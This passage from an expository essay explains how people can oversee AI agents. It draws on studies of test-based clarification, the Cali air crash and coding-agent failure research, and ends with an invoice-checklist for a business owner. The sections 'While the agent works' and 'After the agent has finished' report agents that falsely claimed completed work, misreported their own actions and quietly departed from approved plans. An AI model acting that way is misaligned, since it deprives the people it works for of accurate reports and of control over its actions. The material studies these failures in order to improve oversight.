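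Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers from industry and academia. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the correct program among five suggestions or report that none was correct. They had no tests in one task, judged two tests first in another, and had to supply the expected outputs themselves in another.

| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
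| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Judging tests significantly improved accuracy, but supplying outputs did not, and the differences in time were not significant. The tests also removed one or two wrong programs before people chose, but that would raise the chance of guessing correctly only from 20 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from people understanding the task or the programs better. The experiment was small, and the participants worked from somebody else's description, so it doesn't show how well tests bring out a person's own wishes.

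People can also approve the wrong test. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that if the system had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too. One wrong answer from a user makes TiCoder discard every correct program. With a simulated user who never made mistakes, accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. Real users would probably gain less.

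General conditions are easier to misread than single cases, as the errors with temporal logic showed. Lahiri describes a condition that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements.

Software can detect some of these faults by altering correct answers. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right result is 2, 3, and the condition accepts it. If the software changes the result to 2, 5, the condition rejects it. But it accepts 2 alone, which shows that it doesn't require a complete result. This method needs a correct answer to start from, and Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can ultimately say what is correct.

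TiCoder's way of choosing tests can also miss a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share. If every program treats the landlord as a supplier, no test about the landlord will distinguish between them, so the owner is never asked about it. She should therefore add a few test invoices of her own.

### The Cali accident

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes how the pilots gave their flight computer an instruction that didn't mean what they thought, and the computer carried it out exactly.

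The controller had offered the pilots a different runway from the one in their computer, which left them little time to prepare. They decided to fly straight to Rozo, a radio beacon near that runway. Their chart labelled Rozo "R", so one of the pilots entered R. In the computer, R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles away. Colombia had assigned the same letter to both beacons, but the database couldn't hold duplicates, and the company that compiled it had given the letter to the beacon near the larger city. Entering R brought up a list of 12 beacons with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. The pilots didn't know that they had to type Rozo's full name to select it.

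The pilot executed the entry. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and flew east for about a minute while it continued to descend.

A check beforehand could have caught the mistake. When investigators entered R in a simulator, a dashed line appeared on the map, pointing off the display to the east-northeast. The aircraft turned only after they executed the command. American Airlines also required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get each other's approval before changing course through the computer. Aeronautica Civil concluded that the pilots did neither, mainly because they had put themselves under time pressure.

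The investigators attributed the aircraft's departure from its course to the entry. The pilots then realised they were off course and turned right to get back to the line of the runway, and this second turn took them towards the mountain. The official list of probable causes is broader:

- The pilots planned and carried out the approach inadequately and used the automation inadequately.
- They didn't abandon the approach despite many signs that they should.
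- They lost track of their height, the terrain and the position of important beacons.
- They didn't return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing.

The list doesn't include the wrong entry as a separate item, though the entry presumably falls under the inadequate use of automation. The contributing factors include the mismatch between the names on the chart and in the computer, the pilots' hurry, and the speedbrakes, which the pilots left extended when they tried to climb. If they had retracted the speedbrakes promptly, the aircraft might have cleared the trees.

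A restatement had also failed a few minutes earlier. The controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the pilots to report when they passed Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain repeated this as "cleared direct to Cali VOR", and the controller confirmed it. The captain then programmed a direct course, which deleted Tulua from the display, and the pilots later flew past the beacon without realising it. The controller had taken the captain's words to mean what he had instructed, much as the owner would take "I will pay the supplier invoices" to mean what she had asked for.

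If she has two suppliers called Harris, an agent could pick the wrong one, as the flight computer did with R. She wouldn't catch the mistake in a preview that shows only "Harris, $400", but she might if it showed the full company name and the last digits of the account number.

### While the agent works

The Cali pilots had a display that showed where they were going, but neither monitored the flight path for over a minute. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that reliable automation can make people complacent, so they monitor it less and understand its state less well when they need to step in.

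Progress reports let the owner monitor an agent without watching it. They should show when the agent has stalled or left the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 accounts of failure in Reddit posts about agents. In 15 percent of them, the agent kept running without making progress, and in 12 percent it strayed from the expected course. Approving a plan beforehand is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. One user's complaint, as paraphrased by the researchers, was "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

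However, in another 10 percent of the accounts, the agent reported actions it hadn't taken, much as CoScripter reported scripts as complete when they had failed. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. People chose to post these accounts, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail. The accounts do suggest that "Harris paid" is a poor progress report. A better one includes the bank's reference for the payment, which the owner can look up.

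She can also make the agent pause for approval, but if it pauses too often, she may stop reading what she approves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The company has made a mode with fewer prompts the default on several plans, and says that in its own tests this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure.

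Experienced users seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to pause only before steps that are hard to undo. Every supplier payment would count, but the owner could release the day's payments together. She would look at one list instead of answering a prompt for each invoice, and this would delay payments by at most a day.

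### After the agent has finished

Suppose the owner tells the agent to hold doubtful invoices for Friday's list, and it holds one that was due on Wednesday. The agent has followed her instruction, so she will find the problem only if she compares the result with her goal, which is to pay each supplier the right amount, once and on time. The agent's own log is a poor source for this, because an agent that misread the task will have logged its work according to the same misreading. The suppliers' monthly statements are better, since they show what each supplier thinks she owes.

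Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check finished work. In their study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience using agents did not. Some of the developers Dhanorkar studied likewise treated passing tests as a guarantee that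 the code was correct.

Two other tasks had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. When a hidden defect came in the task right after one of these, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Showing people what they missed may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, although practice could also explain some of the increase.

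The failures that are hardest to notice may also be the most severe. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures, and the kinds they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Users who said they had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who said they hadn't. But users who had experienced a failure without noticing it would have said they had never experienced it.

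In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent of these episodes and had misreported its own work in 23 percent. In 44 percent of the misreadings, the request had left something unspecified. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

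The logs show a resolution in only 9 percent of the episodes. In 91 percent of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3 percent it corrected itself. The 3 percent is probably too low, because the study left out any mistake that an agent fixed before the developer objected. It also left out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to developers stepping in early, and doubt that the number will stay this low as agents work for longer unsupervised.

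Correcting the result may not correct the misunderstanding. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users who reject a result, explain what they want and then run into new misunderstandings. In Tang and colleagues' data, 52 percent of sessions that came after a problem session also had a problem, compared with 34 percent of other sessions. The difference may be because some projects are harder than others. Still, if the owner finds the agent has paid the landlord, she should change her standing instruction as well as recover the money.

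She doesn't have to check everything. If one of forty invoices is wrong and she opens ten at random, she has a 25 percent chance of finding it. If four are wrong, she has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are therefore better at revealing a misunderstanding that affects many invoices than an isolated slip.

### A checklist for the invoices

- **Before:** The owner asks for a list of the companies the agent would pay, and looks for any that don't belong.
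- **Before:** She has the agent process last month's invoices without access to the bank, and compares its payments with hers.
- **Before:** She decides what should happen to a second copy of a bill, an invoice in euros and a delivery two boxes short, then checks what the agent would do.
- **During:** She releases payments once a day from a list that shows full company names, amounts and account numbers.
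- **During:** She requires a bank reference for every payment the agent reports.
- **After:** She compares the suppliers' statements with her bank statement each month, and opens ten invoices at random even if nothing seems wrong.
- **After:** When she finds a misunderstanding, she rewrites the instruction and repeats the trial run.
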